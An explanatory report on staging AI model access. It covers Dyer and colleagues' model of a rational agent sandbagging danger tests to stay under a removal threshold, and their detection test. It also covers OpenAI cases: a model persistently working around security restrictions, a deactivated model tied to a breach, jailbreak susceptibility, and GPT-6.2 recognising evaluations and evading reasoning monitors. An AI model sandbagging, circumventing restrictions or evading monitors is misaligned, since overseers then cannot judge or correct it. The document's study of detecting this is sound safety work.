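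The agent faces 50 test tasks and has five ways to answer each, with average danger scores of 78.4, 54.9, 53, 25 and 2.4. The agent is misaligned, and its reward equals its danger score. If its total danger score reaches a threshold, the evaluator removes it and it forfeits all its reward. If it finishes the tests below the threshold, it can act freely for another *T*′ steps, earning an average reward of 78.4 per step.

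Always giving the most dangerous answer would take the total to 200 by about the third task. A rational agent therefore holds back. Dyer and colleagues prove that, close enough to the threshold, it prefers the answer with the best chance of survival whenever its running total is at least

*w*/*v* − 78.4*T*′.

Here *w* is the most that another answer could add to the agent's reward during the tests, and *v* is the least by which another answer would lower its chance of survival. If a riskier answer could add at most 200 to the reward but would lower the chance of survival by at least 5 percentage points, then *w*/*v* is 4,000, and the promise of 52 free steps is enough to make the agent play safe.

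In simulations with a lenient threshold of 1,000, the agent's best strategy was to give the most dangerous answer for the first 5 to 10 tasks and then mix in safer ones. With a threshold of 200, the agent used the safest answer sooner and more often.

Dyer and colleagues use this pattern to test for sandbagging. They calculate how likely an incapable agent that always gives the safest answer would be to produce the observed scores, then divide by how likely the rational sandbagger would be to produce them. The evaluator assumes the agent is sandbagging unless this ratio is high enough. The calculation resembles Wald's, but it uses the whole record at once instead of stopping early. For a given chance of wrongly clearing a sandbagger, no other test clears more incapable agents.

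In 10,000 simulated runs for each type of agent, the test separated sandbaggers from incapable agents almost perfectly when the threshold was 500, even with a free period of 10²⁰⁰ steps. It was almost useless with a threshold of 100 and only 100 free steps. A lenient threshold lets the sandbagger collect some reward, which gives it away, while a strict one forces it to behave just like an incapable agent. A threshold of 100 is also hard for the incapable agent to stay under, because its safest answers would total 120 on average over 50 tasks.

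Dyer and colleagues suggest not letting the agent know how strict the threshold is, or that it might later act freely for a long time. An evaluator could also actually shorten that free period by continuing to monitor the agent after release and keeping the power to demote it.

The test works only if the evaluator can calculate what a sandbagger would do. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that knew about the test could hold back in a different pattern. Their comparison also didn't include agents of moderate ability, whose scores might resemble a sandbagger's. They used simulated decision-makers, not language models.

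### Withdrawing and widening access in practice

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that moved down a tier and back up. OpenAI had built the model to work on its own for very long periods, and employees had limited, monitored access to it. The model persistently worked around obstacles, including security restrictions, in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI would not have had this evidence if it had kept the model entirely out of use.

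OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the work. Checking each action separately had not been enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

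Replaying known failures is a sensible condition for restoring access, but it is a weak test for new failures, because OpenAI had used the known ones to design the safeguards. The weeks without a serious incident are better evidence, but how good depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI did not give. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of sessions lead to a serious failure, a principal needs about 299 independent sessions without one.

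Some withdrawn models are not reinstated. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part in the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI has not publicly named the model.

OpenAI also restored training in steps after the breach. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, then resumed smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

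OpenAI staged access to GPT-6 Astra by user and by task. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the version released in September would review and patch code but would not write demonstration attacks. OpenAI planned to relax some limits later so that trusted users could do work such as analysing malware. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, to a few vetted customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that access was due to widen over the following weeks to everyone approved for that programme, and that GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs without its deployment safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. The lower rate is a reason to trust the model with more, but access depended as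 much on the vetting of customers.

OpenAI gave its next general model tighter default limits, an example of a falling schedule. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts in one internal test, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI restricted high-risk requests more strictly and conceded that the new model was less useful than the old one even for permitted security work.

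PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* described the release as a loosening of restrictions, because OpenAI had put on general sale abilities comparable to those it had limited to vetted teams two weeks earlier. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns what the model will do by default and the other what it can do. How much this difference matters depends on how well the refusals withstand jailbreaks. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models were at first easier to jailbreak, after which the company adjusted what they refuse.

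OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days after it released GPT-6 Astra. A principal who had spent those weeks building a record on Astra could carry only part of it over to the new model. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, as thezvi reports. A clean record therefore needs more checking than before, because the new model may be better at telling when someone is recording its behaviour.
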